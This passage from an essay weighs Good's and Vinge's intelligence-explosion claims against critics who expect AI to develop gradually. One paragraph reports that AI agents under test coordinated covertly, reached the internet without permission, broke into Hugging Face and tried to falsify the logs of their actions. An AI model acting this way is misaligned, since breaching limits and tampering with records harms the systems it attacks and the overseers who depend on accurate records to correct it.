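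Other writers treat Good's claim as a forecast that has had time to come true and hasn't. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses it under a heading about sixty years without empirical validation, and finds no inflection point and no self-accelerating redesign. This is a weak test, because Good's claim was about what an ultraintelligent machine would do, and nobody had built one in those sixty years. Anthropic has since reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This is the beginning of the loop that Good described, though not an explosion.

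Critics can be as careless with the original texts as the writers they criticise. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes Good as writing "far beyond the human level in all respects" and gives a page number, but those words don't appear in his famous paragraph.

A better argument against the one-chance view is that AI is improving in steps, and each step exposes faults while they are still survivable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect its effects to spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. On this view, people will correct AI as they corrected aircraft and medicines, through a long series of accidents, inquiries and repairs.

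An incident in July 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People found out, outside investigators published an account within weeks, and OpenAI could change its precautions, which is how correction is supposed to work. But the agents had tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Correction depends on accurate records, and a more capable system might have succeeded in falsifying them.

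Good and Vinge offer support to those who fear there will be only one chance. Good's warnings about the machines' aims and docility, and Vinge's about planning for a hard takeoff, are reasons to worry about a fast transition if one happens. But neither man established that one would happen, and anyone who assumes the transition will take only hours needs an argument from another source.

The critics can fairly point out that Good's dates have passed, that his premise about critical size failed, and that Vinge gave no calculation for his estimate that the transition could take hours. They cannot yet count Vinge's date against him. They could also make more use of Good, whom both sides quote on the intelligence explosion. He hoped that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers would lengthen the transition, which makes him an early advocate of slowing it down.
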